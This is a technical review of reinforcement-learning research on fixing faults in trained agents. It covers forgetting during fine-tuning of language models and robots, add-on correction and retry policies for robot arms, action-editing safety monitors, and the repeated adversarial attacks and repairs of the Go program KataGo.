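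The other two experiments had a state coverage gap. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers trained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game with PPO and a random network distillation bonus. In repeated tests, its success in Room 7 dropped considerably under plain fine-tuning. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the room again, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, success in Room 7 stayed close to its original level. Cloning also gave a higher score in the whole game, though it didn't prevent the loss when the first training had started from Room 14.

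In the robot task, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy had mastered the last two stages but not the first two. Plain fine-tuning learned no faster than training from scratch, and after 100,000 steps, success in the final stage had already fallen to zero. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so practice at hammering could only have damaged performance in the later stages through the shared layers. With behavioural cloning on 10,000 stored states, the robot completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time, which requires an average success rate of about 95 per cent per stage. Episodic memory came second and EWC third.

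Retaining old behaviour also preserves its mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that this can stop a poor policy from improving, and that it may be hard to identify the states where the old behaviour is worth keeping. They did not test models with more than a billion parameters.

### Why an agent's own attempts do less damage

In language models, the amount of forgetting depends heavily on where the training examples come from. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy given answers. The fine-tuning used only correct answers from a larger model. The researchers trained each model on one skill and measured its accuracy on others, including mathematics and handling unsafe requests. Values in the table are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that the other skills improved.

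| Model and target skill | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
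| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, learned less but also forgot little.

On-policy data changes a policy more gently, as a single choice between actions illustrates. Suppose a policy takes the correct action with probability 0.001. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A supervised example of the correct action pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. If the correct action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, reinforcement learning pushes the score up with an average strength of 0.001 × 0.999, a thousandth of the supervised strength, because the policy so rarely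 tries the action. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly adjusts what the policy already does, while supervised learning can force large changes.

If the cart almost never brakes, training it on its own attempts will disturb little of its other behaviour but also teach it little about braking. Demonstrations can teach it to brake, but they put more of its other behaviour at risk.

Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when all the answers came from the original model. When they instead collected new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, the model learned the target skill about as well as with ordinary supervised training and forgot little or nothing. This takes less computation than generating new attempts for every update.

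Researchers still disagree about why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. One proposal is that it keeps the policy closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that retained more after reinforcement learning even though, by that measure, it had moved further from the original than it did after supervised training. Supervised training seemed to overwrite parts of the network that the old task used. In a theoretical model of classification, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds that supervised training can also disturb earlier knowledge by copying the style of its examples, even when every example is correct.

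The choice of teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Gemma model and a Qwen model, both trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in the Gemma model than in the Qwen model, whose behaviour was closer to the teacher's. On one set of difficult science questions, the supervised Qwen model outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning.

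### When reinforcement learning still forgets

Low forgetting after one round of training doesn't guarantee low forgetting after several. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that takes images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen. The table compares average accuracy on each task just after training on it with average accuracy after all five. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

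| Training | Just after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, the paper's method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning lost less than supervised training, but still lost 11 to 14 points without a KL penalty. The penalty helped this model somewhat, though its benefit was not consistent across the three model sizes tested. Luo and colleagues argue that it measures the wrong thing. Like kickstarting, it compares the old and new policies on the current task, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. They prove that

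|change in expected reward on an old task| ≤ B · √(H·D/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, measured on text that the old policy wrote. With rewards of 0 or 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and D = 0.00002, success on the old task can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The divergence on new-task data gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar.

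Measuring D requires data from the old task, which a developer may no longer have. CPO instead marks the parameters that moved the most after each task, on the assumption that the policy depends on them. During later tasks, it applies a penalty proportional to how far these parameters move. When the researchers marked parameters at random, final accuracy was only 56.2 per cent.

CPO also raised the model's average on 11 other benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3, whereas GRPO lowered it to 53.1. Despite the higher average, the CPO-trained model's score on questions about photographs of real scenes fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

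Robot models have given more encouraging results. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models on simulated manipulation tasks, one after another, with GRPO and no retention method. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

On one set of tasks, the model ended with an average success rate of 81.2 per cent and average forgetting of only 0.3 percentage points. Adding EWC reduced the final success rate to 66.1 per cent because it restricted learning when there was almost no forgetting to prevent.

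This result depended on combining reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large model. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, forgetting rose to 78.7 points. When they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, it rose to 40.9 points. A 12-million-parameter network, used in place of the 7-billion-parameter model, lost most of its initial ability. LoRA's low rank can't fully explain its benefit, since raising the rank from 32 to 512 left forgetting at 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that training all the parameters changes a few layers far more than the rest.

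*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA can degrade earlier abilities as much as full fine-tuning does. Hu and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because their supervised model also used LoRA and forgot far more than any other version. Hu and colleagues' tasks were also more alike than the five tasks Luo and colleagues used, which may have made forgetting easier to avoid.

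Small control agents trained from scratch have less protection against forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO agents lost earlier skills when the task changed. SAC agents kept them until new experience had replaced too many of the stored examples from old tasks. A repair can disappear in the same way when later training no longer includes the fault.

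### Does reinforcement learning restore lost abilities?

Developers often train a language model on supervised examples first and then by reinforcement learning. An influential study by Chu and colleagues concluded that models memorise in the first stage and learn to generalise in the second. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the study's main result in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* but disputed its interpretation. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly restores abilities the model lost through too much supervised training.

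In one of their tasks, a card game, the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of generalisation. The researchers saved 1,100 successive checkpoints of a Llama model during supervised training. Its success under the new rules peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its success under the training rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning from a later checkpoint restored much of the lost performance under the new rules but never exceeded the earlier peak.

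The recovery worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues found that PPO needed a balance of successes and failures, with roughly 40 to 80 per cent success on the training game. They explain that reinforcement learning can help here because many hands have several correct solutions. The supervised loss discourages every solution except the one in the data, while reinforcement learning rewards any solution that reaches 24.

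Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with the model at the end of supervised training, while Jin and colleagues compared it with the best checkpoint from that training, so both sets of results can be correct. But they would lead a developer to different decisions. If Jin and colleagues are right, testing earlier checkpoints on unfamiliar cases might recover the same ability without any reinforcement learning. A developer can't find the right checkpoint from the ordinary training and test losses, because both were still falling when generalisation began to decline.

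Their conclusion may not hold for other tasks. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 7.4 to 14.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for the best supervised model in their comparison. They don't report the base model's score, so some of the improvement could still come from recovering older knowledge.

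### Keeping the old policy or the old data

A developer may have both an old policy and the data that trained it, and the two can differ in quality. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose preserving whichever has the higher average return. They studied agents that first learned from a fixed dataset and then continued by interacting with a simulated environment. Their framework divides the best return reached during fine-tuning into three parts:

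best return = J_off + stability + plasticity

J_off is the higher of the old policy's return and the average return in the old data. Stability is the largest drop below J_off, written as a negative number. Plasticity is the gap between the worst and best returns during fine-tuning. If the old policy scores 60, the data averages 40, and the agent falls to 30 before climbing to 90, the three terms sum to 60 − 30 + 60 = 90. The equation is true by definition, so the framework should be tested by whether J_off predicts which methods work.

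Some methods preserve the old policy, for example by collecting new experience before making any updates, so that the first updates do less damage. Others preserve the existing data by mixing it into each training batch, sometimes after resetting the network to random parameters. Li and colleagues compared the best method of each kind in 63 settings, running each method 10 times per setting.

| Stronger source | Settings | Preserving the policy was better | No clear difference | Preserving the data was better |
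|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Old data | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings. Always predicting that preserving the policy was better would have been right in only 27. Doing both often worked worse than choosing one, because it restricted the agent too much.

*RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* extends the idea to language models and robots. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong language model often performs as well as its supervised data, so developers can usually discard the data and stay close to the policy. Robots and models facing hard reasoning problems may perform far below their demonstrations, which makes the data more valuable. Li and colleagues haven't tested this extension at the same scale.

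A single average return could mislead someone repairing a rare fault. The cart's old policy outperforms most recorded deliveries on ordinary trips, but a few recordings show a driver steering round a pallet better than the cart ever does. A rule based on that average would favour the old policy overall, while the repair needs the old policy for ordinary trips and the recordings for the pallet.

### Networks that have stopped changing

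Too much earlier training can also make an agent hard to repair, because further training no longer changes the network in useful ways. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In 13 of the 23 settings where the old data was stronger, Li and colleagues got better results by resetting the network completely than by continuing from the old parameters, even though the reset erased everything the network had learned.

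Liu and colleagues studied loss of plasticity in language models. They gave one copy of their model two passes through a set of supervised mathematics examples and another copy 32 passes, then trained both with GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-pass copy scored 10.0 per cent across eight benchmarks, compared with 9.1 per cent for the two-pass copy. Afterwards, the 32-pass copy scored 14.9 per cent and the two-pass copy 17.0 per cent.

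The heavily trained copy had become overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other copy. When a model keeps producing the same answer, GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. The heavily trained copy had larger gradients than the other copy, but its parameters changed less and its rewards improved less.

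Their remedy, called Rejuvenation, first averages the overtrained model with the base model from before supervised training:

θ = α·θ_overtrained + (1 − α)·θ_base, with α = 0.5

It then finds the small share of neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions and resets them to their values in the base model. The treated model scored only 5.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, so the treatment removed much of what supervised training had taught. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 17.5 per cent. Averaging alone gave 17.0, most of the improvement over 14.9. The copy with two passes also reached 17.0 without any treatment, so stopping earlier would have worked nearly as well.

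Rejuvenation had mixed results on a larger model that uses software tools to handle customer-service tasks. It succeeded on 77.0 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 70.3 per cent for reinforcement learning on the overtrained model, but on 17.5 per cent of airline tasks, compared with 19.9 per cent. The method also requires the base model, which a developer with only the finished agent may not be able to obtain.

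## Can the correction be kept apart from the original policy?

To avoid the risk of forgetting, a developer can freeze the policy's parameters and add a separate part that acts only when something has gone wrong. This part has to recognise the fault and produce a better action.

Most recent work of this kind concerns robots that run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers usually train VLAs by imitation and often train the added part with reinforcement learning.

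### Why a robot carries on after a mistake

Suppose a robot arm closes its gripper just beside a block, then lifts the empty gripper and moves it to the bowl. The robot could still finish the task, but not by continuing its planned movements. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) calls this a failure state, meaning that the robot has not reached its goal and must work out what its mistake changed and correct it before continuing.

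*FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why VLAs rarely go back for an object they failed to grasp. In successful demonstrations of putting a block in a bowl, the arm is always holding the block as it moves to the bowl. The policy may therefore learn to choose its next movement from the arm's position, whether or not the gripper is holding anything. Demonstrations also rarely show anyone going back for a missed object, so a policy that detects the miss may still have no example to follow.

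*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four policies recovered from their own mistakes without help. π₀.₅ recovered in 30.8 per cent of cases, Wall-X in 20.5 per cent, ACT in 6.5 per cent (2 of 31 cases) and SmolVLA in 3.2 per cent. More time helped little in Landeg and Tambe's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), where doubling the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks raised the success rates of three VLAs by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

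### Adding a correction to each action

A residual policy learns an adjustment to the frozen policy's action:

final action = base action + β · correction

Here β is 1 when the correction is on and 0 otherwise. If the warehouse cart's policy commands 1 metre per second towards a fallen pallet, a correction of −1 stops it. Developers often keep corrections small so that the robot stays close to its usual behaviour. But if the correction were limited to 0.25 metres per second, the cart would still hit the pallet at 0.75 metres per second.

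*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one residual policy for each type of failure. The method runs the frozen VLA in simulation and uses a separate vision-language model to sort the failures into categories, such as a dropped can or a vegetable in the wrong dish. It then trains each category's residual policy with PPO, starting episodes from states that reproduce the failure.

The reward measures progress in reaching, grasping, placing or closing, depending on the failure. The robot earns nothing for placing until it has hold of the object, which stops the residual policy from pursuing that reward too early. In simulation, the VLA succeeded in 36.7 per cent of trials without a correction, 40.0 per cent with a correction rewarded for every part of the task, 48.3 per cent with one rewarded only for the relevant parts, and 66.7 per cent with the full method. In vegetable sorting,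 the correction rewarded for every part lowered success from 30 to 20 per cent, which shows that a poor correction can make the robot perform worse even though freezing the original policy protects its parameters.

On a real robot, the full method raised the success rate from 26.7 to 61.7 per cent. The second model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and switches on a correction if it recognises a failure with enough confidence. If the failure is of an unfamiliar type, the VLA continues without a correction. The model correctly classified 84.6 per cent of 117 failures. All of these were known types, so the figure does not show how often the model misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

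Hu and colleagues also tested RLinf, a system for training VLAs by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 12 per cent of the simulated trials, well below the frozen VLA's 36.7 per cent, so the result may reflect an unsuccessful training run more than a general weakness of fine-tuning the whole policy.

### Switching to a retry policy

A developer can also hand control to a different policy until the robot has recovered. FoRe does this for missed grasps. If the gripper should be holding something but a force sensor reads close to zero, the controller switches to a retry policy. Once the sensor detects contact again, the robot resumes carrying.

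Peng and colleagues do not freeze the original VLA. They use the force readings to divide the demonstrations into two stages, then train one policy to approach and grasp and another to carry and place. The retry policy starts as a copy of the grasping policy and improves through reinforcement learning. To create practice situations, the researchers put the arm where it would normally be carrying an object but leave the object on the table. The robot makes several attempts from each situation and earns a reward of 1 if it can lift the object and 0 otherwise. As in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a situation if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Starting from a competent grasping policy makes such uniform results less likely.

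On simulated tasks with a suction gripper, FoRe raised the success rate of a small VLA from 69.2 to 87.6 per cent. In tests with parts of the method removed, separate policies for the two stages, with switching based on force, accounted for 7.0 points of the gain, retrying with the ordinary grasping policy for another 6.2, and reinforcement learning on the retry policy for the last 5.2. On a real robot, success rose from 26.7 to 51.7 per cent for the same VLA and from 48.3 to 70.0 per cent for π₀.₅. The comparison policies had learned from demonstrations, so these results do not show how FoRe compares with reinforcement learning on the whole policy.

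*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) handles a wider range of failures and provides the most direct comparison with fine-tuning. It trains one policy for the task and another to follow recovery instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the robot, chooses an instruction when something goes wrong, and then checks that the task can continue. If the recovery fails, or the robot has not learned one, a person takes over.

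The researchers also fine-tuned the task policy with a form of DAgger, in which the policy acts, an expert demonstrates what to do in the situations it reaches, and the policy learns from those demonstrations. Recova adds the policy's own successful attempts to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates on four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Policy | Pack pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
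|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| After fine-tuning, with recovery skills | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The recovery skills raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 80 trials. Every task improved, but the overall difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Liu and colleagues did not add the skills to the original task policy on the real robot, so it is unclear how much the skills would have helped without fine-tuning.

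On a simulated benchmark, the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2 scored 33.5 per cent in published results, while Recova, which combines a MolmoAct2 policy with recovery programs, scored 78.8 per cent. However, the programs could take over after the policy had run out of time, and a trial counted as a success even if a program finished the task itself.

### Going back and trying again

The simplest recovery needs no new skill. Landeg and Tambe attach a small network to a frozen VLA, adding less than 1 per cent to its parameters. The network uses the VLA's internal activity to predict whether the attempt will fail. They train it on the VLA's own attempts, labelled only as successes or failures. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the arm retraces its recent path and the unchanged VLA tries again.

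The table shows the results on the long simulated tasks. The VLAs had the same time limit with and without backtracking, and the time spent retreating counted towards it.

| VLA | Success without backtracking | Success with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19.0% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30.3% |

Interrupting an attempt can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If S and F are the original shares of successes and failures, the change in the success rate is

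cF − bS,

where c is the fraction of failures that backtracking rescues and b is the fraction of successes that it spoils. Suppose it rescues 25 per cent of failures and spoils 5 per cent of successes. A policy that originally succeeds 61 per cent of the time would gain 6.7 percentage points, while one that succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time would lose 4.8. A correction that helps a weak policy can therefore harm a strong one.

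False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. In a test on 2,772 recorded attempts by π₀.₅, of which 135 failed, the detector caught 80 per cent of the failures (about 108) and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the successes (about 53), so about a third of its alarms were false. With a lower threshold, it caught 96 per cent of the failures, but more than half of its alarms were false. Backtracking with this lower threshold and longer retreats reduced π₀.₅'s success on the long tasks by 1.9 points.

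Retracing the arm's path does not put a displaced object back, and Landeg and Tambe tested the method only in simulation. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) gives the VLA a new target instead. Before the task starts, the VLA generates images of how the scene should look at later points. After a failure, a selector picks one of these images for the VLA to work towards. This raised success from 56.3 to 74.0 per cent in simulation. The researchers caused the failures themselves and timed the recovery to match them, so the result does not include the errors that a real detector would make.

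### Editing actions before they cause harm

All these robots can recover because a missed grasp does little damage. Recova checks for trouble every 10 seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to get an answer, while the robot keeps moving. A cart heading for a pallet needs a monitor that acts before the collision.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MORTAR*, built such a monitor for simulated robot arms whose policies came from reinforcement learning. A network M(s, a) predicts the safety score of the whole run if the policy takes action a in state s. In these experiments, a positive score means that the robot completes the task. If the prediction is negative, MORTAR looks for a small change p such that

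M(s, a + p) ≥ 0.

The method uses the network's gradient to find which changes to the action would raise the score, and makes up to three adjustments, which takes an average of 1.3 milliseconds per step. It needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the developer cannot inspect or change the policy.

The improvements were modest. The success rate for putting a peg in a hole rose from 82 to 86 per cent for a PPO policy and from 92 to 98 per cent for one trained with a related algorithm, TRPO. A PPO policy for balancing a ball improved from 21 to 29 per cent under a stricter requirement. A TRPO policy that already balanced the ball every time under the ordinary requirement fell to 93 per cent in one results table and stayed the same in another.

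MORTAR's monitor learns from 5,000 runs of the policy it will protect, and a developer must train a new monitor for each combination of policy and task. Well-trained policies rarely fail, so the researchers add random noise to the actions to produce more failures. Noise would make the warehouse cart drive clumsily more often without causing more pallets to fall, and 5,000 ordinary runs would probably include no fallen pallets for the monitor to learn from.

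### The cost of a permanent patch

A frozen policy keeps its fault as well as its abilities, so the robot repeats its original mistake whenever the detector misses a failure. FoRe, for example, can detect a lost grasp only after the gripper has made contact with something, so a robot that keeps closing its gripper in empty air may never trigger a retry.

Switching at the wrong moment causes other problems. When Peng and colleagues made FoRe switch based on force alone, regardless of whether the release was intended, the success rate fell from 87.6 to 80.1 per cent. The controller could no longer distinguish a dropped object from one the robot had just put down, so it could start needless retries.

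Even well-timed switches between policies can make a robot's movement less smooth. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, trained small specialist policies by reinforcement learning to take over from a VLA during delicate steps such as inserting a peg. The specialists succeeded, but their movements were jittery, and the robot's actions could change abruptly at a switch. Each new delicate skill also required another specialist.

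### Teaching the original policy to recover

A developer can use the separate correction temporarily, to generate training data for the original policy. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) freeze a VLA and train residual policies to complete its tasks. They then record the VLA acting for a random number of steps before a residual policy finishes the task. The recordings therefore show how to recover from positions the VLA actually reaches, including poor ones. Recordings of the residual policies working from the start would contain few such positions.

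Finally, the researchers fine-tune the VLA on the recordings and remove the residual policies. On three sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 93.4 to 97.2 per cent for π₀ and from 91.8 to 99.2 per cent for OpenVLA.

Copying a specialist can also pass on its flaws. When Jiang and colleagues let a specialist take over for the final step of a peg-insertion task, the robot succeeded every time. After they fine-tuned the VLA on ten of these runs and removed the specialist, the robot succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. The VLA had copied the specialist's jitter, and it reached situations that the ten runs did not cover.

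Their method, REPAIR, addresses both problems. In each situation, the specialist proposes several short sequences of movements, and its critic, a network that estimates how well each one will turn out, gives them scores q₁, q₂ and so on. REPAIR gives proposal i the weight

w_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ), where z_i = (q_i − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best proposals. With two proposals and τ = 1, the better one receives a weight of 0.88 and the other 0.12. The VLA learns from all the proposals in proportion to their weights, so it does not copy every accidental movement in a single recording. It trains first on situations from the specialist's runs, then on situations it reaches while controlling the robot itself. In the second stage, the specialist supplies proposals but never takes control of the robot.

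The repaired VLA succeeded in all 30 trials on each of six real-robot tasks. With only 30 trials per task, the true failure rate on any one task could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot also moved more smoothly than when the specialists controlled it, with 30 to 68 per cent less jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes.

Fine-tuning the policy instead of freezing it makes forgetting possible again. For the parts of a task that already work, REPAIR trains the VLA to reproduce its earlier actions, much as other repairs do with behavioural cloning. This protects those parts of the tasks in the training data, but a developer would have to test separately whether the VLA can still do other tasks.

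## Does a repair remove the fault or only its known examples?

An agent that passes every test on the failures used to repair it may have learned to avoid the fault in general or only in those cases. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers repaired a program that kept making one kind of mistake, then trained new opponents to provoke the mistake again.

### A blind spot in Go programs

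Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out those moves and the likely replies. With 64 search steps per move, KataGo is stronger than the best humans, and more steps make it stronger.

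*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move, and 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent builds a small group for KataGo to surround. KataGo's stones form a loop, which the opponent then encloses from outside. An amateur would capture the small group inside, but KataGo passes up many chances to save its stones, and its network still predicts a win long after the loop is lost.

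David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026. A group is safe if it contains two "eyes", empty points that the opponent cannot fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but fails for loops. Loops are also under-visited states that rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so the network has few examples from which to learn the exception.

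The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent. It plays thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learns only from its own moves, and can query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It starts against a copy that searches very little, and once it wins often enough, usually 75 per cent of games, it moves on to a copy that searches more.

### Training on the known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start some self-play games from hand-written loop positions. These games made up 0.08 per cent of self-play at first and later a few tenths of a per cent, as players found more kinds of loop. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker.

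Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then resumed training that attacker against the repaired program. Its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent, and it used only 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. They give no search setting for the 92 per cent figure, but their detailed results show how the contest developed over two years:

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's search steps | Games the attacker won |
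|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | Original loop attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Loop attacker adapted to this version | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Loop attacker adapted to this version | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Loop attacker from December 2023 | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift attacker from December 2023 | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Loop attacker adapted to this version | 4,096 | 75% |
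| May 2024 | Loop attacker adapted to this version | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, the developers added positions from the two December attackers to KataGo's training. By May, those attackers won almost no games. But a newly adapted attacker won three-quarters of its games against the May version by using a larger, more oblong loop, a weakness that tests against only the December attackers would have missed. Adapting the attacker took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), compared with about 41,500 to train the May version of KataGo.

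The gift attacker exploits a different weakness. Most Go rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of this rule. KataGo's developer investigated the cause and explained, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, that similar shapes turn up in normal games, where the rule makes no difference and the gift does no harm. The network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. Older KataGo networks misjudge the positions too, so the loop repair probably did not create this weakness.

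### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers had added positions by hand, a few kinds at a time. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a program would become robust if it faced one trained attacker after another. They began with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 and the original attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Fine-tune the program, with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The self-play games help it retain its general skill. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
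2. Freeze the program and fine-tune the attacker against it. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen amount of search, or when the computing budget runs out.

This resembles counterexample-guided repair, except that the search for failures is a full training run. With 256 search steps, each version of the program soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. It also kept beating all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

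The ninth version beat all nine attackers used in its training, the original and those from the first eight rounds. The researchers then tested it against attackers not used in its training. One was the attacker from the ninth round, which no version of the program had trained against. They also trained two fresh attackers without access to any of the intermediate programs. Fresh attacker A started from an early version of the original attacker, before it had discovered loops, and fresh attacker B started from the finished version.

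| Opponent of the ninth version | Search steps of the ninth version | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh attacker A | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh attacker A | 4,096 | 4% |
| Fresh attacker B | 512 | 91% |
| Fresh attacker B | 4,096 | 5% |
| Unrepaired KataGo | 4,096 | 66% |

All three attackers used loops. Attacker A had rediscovered them on its own, in a form where it leaves many of its stones exposed and KataGo fails to capture them. Extra search protected the program well against the fresh attackers but much less against the ninth-round attacker.

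The repair weakened the program's ordinary play. In the last row of the table, the ninth version lost about two-thirds of its games against the unrepaired program, which had the same network design and searched just as much. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength in return for robustness.

A failed attack can make a program look more robust than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the program used 16 search steps or more, but the ninth-round attacker beat the versions from all those rounds, even at 4,096 steps. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies, and two of them had trained only briefly.

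### Does a different network help?

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points. A loop can stretch across much of the board, and KataGo's developer had proposed that the network was learning a local test for whether a group is safe, which failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other.

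The new program learned only from its own games. With 32,768 search steps, it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against it, still won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 steps. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 steps. So convolution can't be the only cause of the fault.

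Including the original attacker's training, this attack took 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times the 563 used for the transformer program it defeated. The result shows that the fault survives a change of network, but not that the transformer program took as little compute to beat as KataGo.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the error in judging loops from 2.58 to 1.07 and the original attacker's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But the test used positions from that attacker's old games. KataGo's hand-written positions had already reduced the same attacker's wins to zero, but an adapted attacker could still beat KataGo.

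### Why the fault kept coming back

One of the two gaps Tseng and colleagues point to is that the defences generalise poorly from their examples. The attackers' loops differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who can beat one loop can beat nearly all of them, but the program had to learn each variation almost separately.

KataGo's developer adds that the number of variations is enormous. A loop may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided. The loop may be racing to capture another group outside it, and each group may have any number of empty points around it. These features combine, so no list of examples covers them all. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly, and the network does not seem to apply enough of what it learns from them to loops.

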